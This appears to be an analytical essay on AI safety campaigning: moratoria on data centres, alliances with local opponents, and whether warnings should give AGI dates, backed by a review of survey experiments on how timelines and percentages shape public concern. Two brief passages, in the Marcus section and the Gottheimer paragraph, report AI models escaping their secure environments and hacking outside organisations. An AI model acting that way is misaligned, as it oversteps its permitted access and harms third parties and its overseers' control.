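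Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. In the magazine Jacobin, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI rather than as the goal, while *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) denies that moratoria will lead to such control. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a full year's national freeze would cause a delay of only months. It also warns that the bill will tie AI safety to weak environmental claims and to one party.

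The leverage argument makes sense for a bill of this kind because the freeze, which is the popular demand, stays in force until Congress passes a comprehensive law. It doesn't work for an ordinary county ban, which has no second demand attached. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* (2026) suggests adding clauses against "untested models" to local bans, mainly so that people will ask what an untested model is. Even the national bill lets Congress decide what counts as comprehensive, so a weak law might end the freeze.

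### Unease that commits nobody

Politicians can easily acknowledge general discontent without conceding much. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump had by March 2026 adopted a plan that made some gestures towards child safety and electricity bills, but also encouraged rapid construction of data centres and sought to override state regulation of AI. The plan offered something to worried parents and ratepayers, but it would remove one of the main ways of restraining AI companies.

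McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, he expects Congress to leave their concerns out. That is a good reason to take part, but to make its demands more binding, a campaign also has to say exactly which law it wants.

Leicht proposes separate organisations, each with a narrow constituency and a narrow demand, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. A politician can't satisfy such a group with a speech about innovation and responsibility. Leicht's model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against sexual images of children.

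Leicht accepts that everyday concerns can be politically useful, and Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that nobody should build a popular movement narrowly around AI safety. But Trippenbach's group wants campaigners to turn each grievance into a case for general rules, whereas Leicht expects a movement that combines many grievances to forget about safety.

### Whether allies would join and stay

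People who stop a data centre in their own town may then stop campaigning. Howell Township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the project was later withdrawn. Understanding AI reports that a developer gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north. There are also signs of wider aims. Legislators in 12 states have proposed temporary bans on new data centres, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike partly over AI, endorsed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

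How long these allies stay depends on what they are angry about. Masley thinks most opponents of data centres object to the buildings themselves. When a poll by the news site Heatmap let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave a reason connected with AI safety. *The American people really hate data centers* (2026) takes the opposite view, noting that 75% of Americans oppose data centres in their area and that a coal plant, which does far more physical harm, has more support. Both could be partly right, because people may hate data centres for what they think AI companies are doing to the country without worrying about a machine escaping control.

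Such people might well stay for a long fight over corporate power, as McCoy is betting, but that fight could pursue goals other than AI safety. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". It recommends remedies including a tax on AI computing and public control of AI, but a publicly owned laboratory could still build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

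Some possible allies don't want to join. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. Chen thinks it would produce a technical bureaucracy that doesn't challenge AI companies' demand for data. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about extinction had alienated some people on the labour left.

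### When people suspect a hidden motive

Humans First put the idea of an alliance into practice. In January 2026, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the organisation that became Humans First, and the centre gave it a start-up loan. It launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. In April it became a purely conservative organisation chaired by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It then turned to data centres and announced a national day of protest for 18 July (Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026).

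Opponents of AI regulation called the group a front for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, wrote of the group's "populist packaging". Leicht had warned of this the year before, arguing that politicians treat a few thousand protesters as a sign of a much wider mood, but will stop once they learn that an interest group recruited the protesters.

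Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* includes a reporter's first-hand account of one of the July protests, in New Jersey. The local organiser says she learned of Kremer's past only that day, from a journalist. Residents had been fighting the data centre before Humans First became involved, and those the reporter spoke to knew little about the group beyond its name, so the group clearly hadn't created their anger. But they had come to stop a data centre, and nothing in the account suggests that they left with a view on superintelligence.

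The argument from candour applies here as much as it does to dates. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the main danger but talks only about jobs leaves out what she most wants her listeners to act on. Sherman avoids this by saying openly that extinction is his primary concern. Masley wants advocates to speak to opponents of data centres as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question, and never to use a statistic they know to be false. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that corrections about data centres often lose too much support to be worthwhile, because they sound condescending. It still favours correcting mistakes, while acknowledging that the companies care little about the places where they build.

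Keeping the strategy secret is hardly an option anyway, because Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use worry about children and jobs to win rules on catastrophic risk, and any lobbyist can quote it.

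## The case for warning of danger without giving a date

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest and lobbying group PauseAI US, thinks campaigners should demand something that makes sense however long AGI takes. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, she argued that advocates had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. She wants an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to go on, so she has little reason to change plans when a forecaster moves a date. She thinks a plan that depends on every new forecast is probably too fragile to pursue.

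Part of her complaint was that she had seen advocates drop projects that might have had the most effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. They acted as if nothing finished after the median year would count, even though half of the probability lies after that year. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value.

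Elmore also doubted that dates persuade anyone. She said they create a sense of panic and are an "invitation to quibble" with the forecast, which lets listeners avoid the evidence behind it. She did not reject all forecasting, though, and named AI 2027 as a worthwhile tool for outreach.

Someone who replied to her agreed that people plan too much around the median, but had a different audience in mind. The respondent argued that most of the people who could make the most important decisions, including those in government, do not yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade, and that well-grounded forecasts had already caught the attention of some. Specifics might also counter the feeling that the outcome is "vaguely inevitable" and nothing can be done. Forecasts do not always cause panic, since some models give later dates than those discussed inside AI companies. Both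 sides argued from experience and had no data on how listeners react.

Elmore's demand for a pause doesn't require a particular year, but it depends on timing more than she suggests, because a pause is much easier to defend if the danger is fairly near. If superintelligence is five years away, pausing now gives up a few years of better software for a chance to avoid disaster, whereas if it is 60 years away, the same pause could give up decades of useful systems that were never going to be dangerous.

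### How near is near enough

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, says the case for safety "isn't about imminence". He is quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study AI risk or campaign about it. The interviews followed the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when White House advisers were dismissing talk of imminent AGI. Most interviewees said their timelines had grown slightly longer over the past year, but they had not changed their minds about the danger.

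Helen Toner told the same interviewer that AGI would be a huge deal if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years, and that "a lot of people" should be working on it. By that standard, people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 should both want a large effort to begin now.

However, Toner was talking about how many people should work on the problem. Research costs far less than halting an industry, so a danger 30 years away could easily justify research without justifying a halt. People who say that timing doesn't matter should say which policy they mean.

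### Statements without dates

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known undated warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

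Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*) that the 22-word sentence was meant to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. A date would have given them something else to disagree about. Two months earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause had attracted more than 1,000 signatures, but not many from the leading AI companies. That letter asked the companies to stop work, while the later sentence asked them for nothing in particular, so the missing date is unlikely to be the main reason they preferred the sentence.

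The comparison with pandemics is a good defence of leaving out the date, because nobody expects a health minister to name the year of the next pandemic before stockpiling vaccines. But a minister can look at how often pandemics have happened, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Hendrycks said in the press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before COVID-19 and that it was not too early for guardrails on AI. Epidemiologists had been giving undated warnings for years by then, which is discouraging for campaigners.

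The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning nonprofit, organised a stronger statement in 2025. Nolan (2025) covered its launch on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public clearly supports it. The demand sets conditions rather than a date, so it would be the same in 2028 or 2048. Russell, who signed, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

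The demand has no date, but the text around it mentions timing. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes the statement's description of companies racing to build such systems within "the coming decade". Hardin (2026) writes in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Someone who read the demand along with this text would come away with a rough date.

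In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a third text without a dated forecast, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The signatories write that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and they call the effect on the pace of progress hard to predict (text reproduced by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Since the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, people who disagreed about whether or when that would be necessary could all sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know, but that having no plan would be negligent.

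The letter is vague about the harm as well as the date. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for decades, complained that "emerging risks" might mean today's security failures or the replacement of humanity by machines. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures. So the letter only partly fits the third position, whose supporters want to state the danger plainly.

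### Easy calls and hard calls

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are specific about the harm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But as Adler points out in a review with the same title, the book does not argue that superintelligence will come soon, or within any particular period.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but it is easy to predict that a particular ticket will lose. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into hot water, but the ice will certainly melt. They think the outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is an easy call, and the year it will arrive is a hard one.

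The physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, in a letter to the president signed by Albert Einstein. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Szilard as a historical example and correctly notes that he could not have told the government that a bomb would be ready for testing in six years. But the letter did say that a nuclear chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved "in the immediate future", which gave the president a reason to hurry even without a date for the bomb.

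The website also lists forecasts that turned out badly. In 2021, Metaculus users expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025. These examples are good evidence that nobody can name the year reliably. The forecasts also all erred in the same direction, so a reader might reasonably conclude that AGI will come sooner than forecasters think, which is itself a view about timing.

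MIRI writes in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than 20 years away. It calls this a guess, because there is no formal method for calculating a year. Researchers can predict how some measures of performance improve with more computing power, but MIRI thinks those measures reveal little about what a system will be able to do in practice. It also expects progress to speed up suddenly once AI passes certain thresholds, such as being able to improve itself. If so, the date will stay uncertain until superintelligence is about to arrive or already exists.

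*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* explains why Soares and his co-author don't campaign on jobs or chatbots instead. They think audiences notice when speakers hide their real concern, that frank conversations go better than advocates expect, and that rules on lesser problems won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares recalls a dinner at which people raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI, perhaps within three years. Such stories show that some politicians are receptive, but Soares tends to meet those who are already willing to discuss the subject.

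Their last reason is that "time is plausibly short", too short to lead people gradually from familiar worries to worrying about extinction. They say they can't rule out company heads' expectation that AI will surpass human researchers in one to four years. So part of the case for stating the book's main argument bluntly depends on timing, although the argument itself requires no date.

Even without a year, sceptics can still dispute the claim that everyone would die, which is harder to accept than any date. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book but doubts that AI's current path will lead to extinction. He still favours prudent steps against the worst outcomes.

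### Borrowed dates

ControlAI and PauseAI both warn of extinction, and both sometimes avoid dates. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British parliamentarians support, contains none, and the group's briefings for legislators rely on the undated sentence from 2023. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, written for the general public, does not avoid dates. PauseAI, the international network, also varies its wording across its *FAQ*, its guide for spokespeople (*Core messaging and talking points*), and a page on urgency (*Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*).

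| Text | What it contains about timing |
|---|---|
| ControlAI, statement for parliamentarians | Nothing |
| ControlAI, page for the public | Many experts think superintelligence could arrive "within just a few years"; quotations from Kokotajlo about 2027 and Amodei about 2026 or 2027 |
| PauseAI, answers to common questions | It might take months or decades, and "nobody knows for sure" |
| PauseAI, guide for spokespeople | "We may have less than a decade" |
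| PauseAI, page on urgency | A small chance that it is months away; Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024 |

Most of the dates campaigners cite are other people's forecasts. PauseAI advises its spokespeople to point out that AI companies expect to succeed within a few years, and to add that "if they're even half right, we need to act now". Campaigners can then convey some of the urgency of a forecast without having to defend one. If the forecast is wrong, they can say the companies were exaggerating, though listeners may not remember whose forecast it was.

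Dates taken from other people's forecasts can also become outdated. PauseAI's page still showed the estimate for 2024 long after that year had ended. A 15% estimate isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen, but a new reader will probably see a failed prediction.

The guide also tells spokespeople that surveys of AI researchers "consistently show" a majority expecting transformative AI within a decade. The large 2023 survey doesn't support this, since its median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. "Transformative" could mean something less demanding, but a well-informed journalist is likely to challenge a spokesperson who repeats the claim.

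### Whether talk of imminent AGI helps the companies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to near dates for a different reason. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down helped speed it up by proclaiming that AGI was close, because this gave the AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

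Marcus's main example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. When Dario Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which accepted a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

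The "perhaps" is appropriate because the Pentagon had plenty of other reasons to want these systems, including the companies' sales pitches and what the products could already do. The effect of a near date is also hard to separate from the effect of describing AI as immensely powerful. Bostrom's bestseller helped to inspire OpenAI's founders when few people thought AGI was imminent. Governments might want a technology that could overpower any country whether or not they hear a date for it.

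Marcus also thought that the near dates were wrong. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models truly acted on their own. A year later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their secure environments and hacked outside organisations. But his political argument doesn't depend on the near dates being wrong. If AGI is close, telling governments so could still encourage a race, as Aschenbrenner's essays did by urging the United States to stay ahead of China.

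Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, even if the date is later. He says that 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

### A range in place of a year

Ord responds by stating his uncertainty in full. He forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median year is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks it would be unreasonable to hold a much narrower view while so many well-informed people disagree.

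Ord thinks forecasting a single year is bad for planning as well as for communication. By his reading, Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

A wide range is weak as a message because a minister can pick whichever part is most convenient. Ord expects this and compares the minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as usual just because the experts also think it may not erupt. A later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to do nothing as one of the errors.

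The volcano example works because it includes a probability for the coming year, which "between 3 and 100 years" does not. A campaigner who wants to use Ord's range would do better to say there is about a one in five chance within five years, which is just as honest and gives the minister something to respond to.

### Why act this year

A legislator who is given no date can agree that AI is dangerous and still put off the subject year after year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Ord's essay both reply that waiting won't help. If nobody can tell when AGI will arrive until it is almost here, a government that waits for certainty will be left with only crude, last-minute measures.

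A better reason for haste is that preparation takes time. Suppose that a treaty and the equipment for verifying it take five years. On Ord's estimate, a government that starts today has a 20% chance of finishing too late. If the yearly risk stays constant, starting a year later raises that to between 23% and 24%. The increase is small, but it is a lot to accept for a year's delay if the danger is extinction.

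This calculation doesn't need a date, but it does need a probability. A campaigner who says only that nobody knows when AGI will come gives the legislator no reason to believe that the next five years carry much risk. PauseAI says that people should act as if very little time is left so that they aren't caught off guard. The same reasoning would apply to any conceivable disaster, so the advice also needs some evidence that early arrival is a real possibility.

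Even a correct warning without a date could look foolish for a long time. If the chance of AGI were 10% in every five-year period, someone who warned of it constantly would still have about a two in three chance of seeing 20 years pass without it.

Recent events can also create urgency. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the employees' letter a week after it came out. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he pointed to the models that had escaped and hacked real organisations, and said they showed the need for mandatory rules. An incident is easier to defend than a forecast because it has already happened. But campaigners can't choose when the next one occurs, and attention may fade before a bill reaches a vote.

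Political calendars are more dependable than forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. A British parliamentarian writing for PoliticsHome in 2026 argued that delaying international talks makes a loss of control more likely, and wanted AI safety on the agenda when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 presidency gives ministers a deadline for starting talks that doesn't depend on such a forecast.

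These answers make a stronger case for preparing now than for banning anything now. A legislator could accept all of them, fund the verification equipment and open treaty talks, and still want to wait for clearer signs of danger before stopping development. To rule out waiting, campaigners need MIRI's further claim that clear signs may never come, or may come too late to act on. People who expect AI to improve gradually, with plenty of warning, will reject that claim.

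## Whether a nearer date makes people more worried or more supportive

Survey experiments can test campaigners' competing claims about how listeners react to dates. If groups read texts that differ only in the date, a clear difference between their answers is probably due to the date.

### One forecast with three different years

In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran an experiment of this kind on 2,440 American adults (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, *The Journal of Politics*, 2025). Three groups read that experts predicted AI and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no timeline.

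Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Nearer dates generally made no difference. People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was decades away, and they were no more supportive of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three dated groups and compared them with the control group, they found that people who had read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment but had the same policy preferences.

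In three experiments that the Berkman Klein Center described in *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang had already found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalization. Those experiments came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so the later result is unlikely to be peculiar to public opinion in 2024.

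The university's press release about the 2024 experiment, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives a confusing account of the effect on worry. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised this worry. Both statements can be true if worry was a little higher in all three dated groups than in the control group, but only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant. "Slightly more anxious" would then describe a difference that the study couldn't distinguish from zero. Menon and Zhang's abstract fits this reading, since it says that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

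According to the press release, the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more believable. That is possible, but luck is also a reasonable explanation. When researchers compare three texts with one control group, there is up to a 14% chance that at least one text will appear to have an effect when none does. It would also be strange if people thinking about their own jobs really found the most distant date the most frightening, because someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060.

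### What the experiment can rule out

A null result means researchers could not distinguish an effect from zero, which is weaker than showing that there is no effect. How large an effect it rules out depends largely on group size. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. The margin of error on a difference between two such groups is about 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this is between five and six percentage points.

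If a nearer date had raised support for retraining from 50% to 60%, the experiment would very probably have detected it, but it would probably have missed a rise from 50% to 53%. The result should discourage campaigners who hope that a date will transform public opinion, at least about jobs. A small effect remains possible, and three points might still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

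The same arithmetic helps explain why the pooled result was clearer than the separate ones. The three dated groups together had about 1,830 people, which lowers the margin of error to about 0.09 standard deviations. If every text raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations, whatever its year, each would have about a 41% chance of showing a significant effect against the control group, and the pooled group would have a 57% chance. It would therefore not be surprising to find a significant effect for the pooled group but for only one of the three texts.

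Averages can also obscure changes in the few people campaigners most need. If a near date persuaded 2% of readers to start phoning their representatives every week, that would be about 12 people in a group of 610, and the group's average answers would barely change. Yet a movement could grow quickly by recruiting 2% of everyone who heard its message. Menon and Zhang measured opinions, so their experiment provides little evidence about this kind of recruitment.

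The larger limitation for AI safety campaigners is the subject, job loss. Losing a job is a familiar problem, and people already have views about a basic income or retraining. Far fewer have a settled opinion on whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence, so a forecast might have more influence on that question. It might instead have less influence if people find an AI takeover hard to believe whatever the date.

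The effect on support also depends on the policy. A worker who expects to lose her job within two years may think it is too late to retrain, though she might see the point of it with ten years' notice. A nearer date could therefore raise her worry and lower her support for retraining, one of the policies in the experiment. An emergency halt to AI development would not have this problem, because it makes more sense the less time there is.

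The participants read one short text that attributed the forecast to experts in general. A reader of *AI 2027* spends much longer reading and learns that one of its authors has a record of accurate predictions. Repetition or a source the audience trusts might make a date more persuasive. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible participants found expert forecasts and could not follow individuals over time.

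Their participants also answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. If disbelief weakened the 2026 text, a similar forecast set two years ahead might do better now that people have seen AI agents do serious work. But a public that already expects rapid change has less to learn from a near date. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the 2024 result is a poor guide to exactly how people would respond today.

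A closer test of the campaigners' question would describe an AI catastrophe and vary only its date. It would include the same warning with no date and a version from a named forecaster, and it would record whether people later signed a petition or contacted a legislator. It would also need more people, about 1,570 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations.

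### Why researchers expected nearness to matter

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms, focusing mainly on why they matter, and about near events in practical detail. The distance can be in time, in space or of another kind. A teacher who hears that AI will replace teachers in 2060 may think about the future of education, but if she hears it will happen in two years, she may think about her pupils and her mortgage.

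For a nearer date to make a reader want the government to act, the concrete picture has to frighten her more than the abstract one, and that fear has to make her favour a particular policy. Menon and Zhang's pooled result suggests that the second step is weak, since people who read the forecasts were more concerned than the control group but supported the same policies.

The theory even suggests that nearness might reduce support. One of its founding experiments tested how people weigh feasibility (whether something is practical) against desirability (whether it is worth having). The theory predicts that feasibility counts for more when a decision is close. A voter may ask whether a basic income proposed for 2060 would be fair, but ask who will pay for one proposed for next year. Campaigners for a treaty with China could face similar practical questions.

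Psychologists are also less sure of the theory than they used to be. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, pointed out that researchers had not carefully estimated its individual effects in large samples with analysis plans fixed in advance. FORRT's database of replications records a failed attempt to repeat the experiment on feasibility and desirability (*The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions*).

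That attempt was part of a set of four tests in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026). In the test of social distance, the answers that were meant to differ only in how abstract they were also differed in how positive they were. After correcting for this, the estimated effect was 0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.07. That interval is narrow enough to rule out any effect of practical importance, but the AI experiment's margin is much wider and can't rule one out. The social-distance result doesn't settle the question about time, but the replication as a whole gave limited support to the theory's predictions, which makes Menon and Zhang's null result less surprising.

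Climate campaigners have faced the same problem for longer. They often blame inaction on the feeling that climate change is a problem for future generations or distant countries, so they try to make it feel closer. Lukas Fesenfeld and Adrian Rinscheid state their conclusion in the title of a 2021 paper, *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*. Menon and Zhang say their own result fits wider research in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for reducing it.

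The comparison with climate change has limits. Many people have held firm opinions about climate policy for years, often in line with their party's, whereas opinions about advanced AI are newer and probably easier to change. Climate change also already has visible effects, so a message about urgency may add little to what people see on the news. Still, getting the same disappointing result on two rather different subjects makes it less likely that Menon and Zhang simply chose an ineffective text.

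### When percentages make a threat seem smaller

AI forecasts typically include numbers other than a date, and *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested another kind of numerical detail in seven experiments in China. In the first experiment, all 322 participants read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group saw only a restatement of the figure. Another saw a list of the industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, manufacturing and sales. The third saw the same list with a percentage beside each industry, mostly between 7% and 9%.

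Participants then judged how likely such unemployment was and answered ten questions about how threatening they found AI. People who saw the percentages gave lower ratings on both measures than either of the other groups. Listing the industries without percentages made no significant difference compared with the plain forecast.

Later experiments compared only the two lists. The averages below are on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean people found AI more threatening.

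| Experiment | Participants | Threat, industries only | Threat, industries with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 4.86 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 266 | 4.71 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 268 | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 264 | 4.60 | 4.21 |

These differences are roughly 0.4 standard deviations, several times the smallest difference Menon and Zhang could have expected to detect. Wu and colleagues think that people treat each industry on a list as further evidence but average a list of percentages, so several small numbers suggest a small risk. The third experiment tested whether the numbers were just too low by using only two categories, services and everything else, with 28% and 30%. The percentages still made AI seem less threatening. In the fourth experiment, the group that saw percentages read a slightly worse forecast, with 59% of jobs lost instead of 58%, but still rated mass unemployment less likely (57 out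 of 100, compared with 62).

In the fifth experiment, the effect appeared mainly among people who are comfortable with ambiguity. Others responded in much the same way to both lists. In the last two experiments, people who saw percentages were also more supportive of AI research and development and more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI. So this difference in presentation, unlike the difference in dates, affected people's views on policy.

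A flaw in the texts may account for part of the result. According to the English translation of the third experiment's version, 28% of the lost jobs will come from services and 30% from all other industries, which leaves 42% unexplained. The figures were evidently meant to be percentages of all jobs. Readers who noticed that the numbers didn't add up may have trusted the forecast less, which would lower their sense of threat for a reason unrelated to averaging.

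Both lists had the same date, 2033, so the experiments don't show whether dates help or hurt. But they should concern forecasters who follow Toby Ord's advice to communicate a whole range. A table that gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in one year and 12% in another resembles the list that people found reassuring. Wu and colleagues divided the risk by industry, not by year, so the comparison is speculative. A cautious forecaster could lead with a running total, such as a 46% chance by the end of 2030, and leave the yearly figures for readers who want them.

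### Whether a near date is news

A forecast can change people's expectations only if it differs from them. Results from American surveys are mixed on whether near dates differ from what people already expect.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which is based on a repeated, nationally representative survey of American adults, found that between 2021 and 2023 people came to expect sentient AI (AI that can have experiences of its own) sooner and sooner. Sentience is different from ability, since a machine might outperform people at every task and feel nothing. Still, the trend suggests that by the time of Menon and Zhang's experiment, many Americans already thought advanced AI was approaching.

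Fears of job loss concern an even nearer date. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Someone who believes that would learn little from a headline about AI replacing workers by 2030.

On more technical milestones, the public expects slower progress than experts do. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so a forecast of 2028 would be earlier than most of the public expects.

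The public's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the survey began in April 2026, the best AI systems could manage tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate, and the median member of the public expected three hours by the end of the year, which is one doubling in eight months. Getting from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half further doublings, but the public's median date for eight hours was more than ten years later. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Even so, the answers suggest that people can predict the next step of an exponential trend but expect it to slow down sharply after that. An explanation of how fast AI has been improving might be more effective with these people than a date alone, because it would give them a reason to believe the date.

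A Swedish survey shows a more basic obstacle. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 adults between June and October 2024 whether AI would bring about each of six developments. They then asked those who said yes when it would happen.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later than that | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
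| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |
| AI that does every job as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |

Nearly three-quarters of Swedes thought AI would never do every job as well as people, a threshold close to some definitions of AGI. Among those who thought it would, the median estimate was 11 to 15 years. Most of the disagreement was about whether AGI will arrive at all. Changing the date in a campaign message from 2040 to 2027 makes little difference to someone who is sure it won't.

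This might help to explain Menon and Zhang's results. If many of their participants doubted that AI could ever replace most workers, they would have been struck more by learning that experts thought it could than by the year given. People who read a forecast would then be somewhat more concerned than the control group, whatever date they saw. That is roughly what happened, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

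The Swedish figures probably overstate how firmly people hold these beliefs. The survey offered only "will" and "will not", so people who had no idea had to pick one or skip the question. Only a quarter of those invited took part. The wording "all types of jobs" also sets a high standard, because it includes plumbing and midwifery. That may be why more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected AI that can do every job, even though superintelligence sounds more advanced. AI researchers' forecasts are similarly sensitive to wording.

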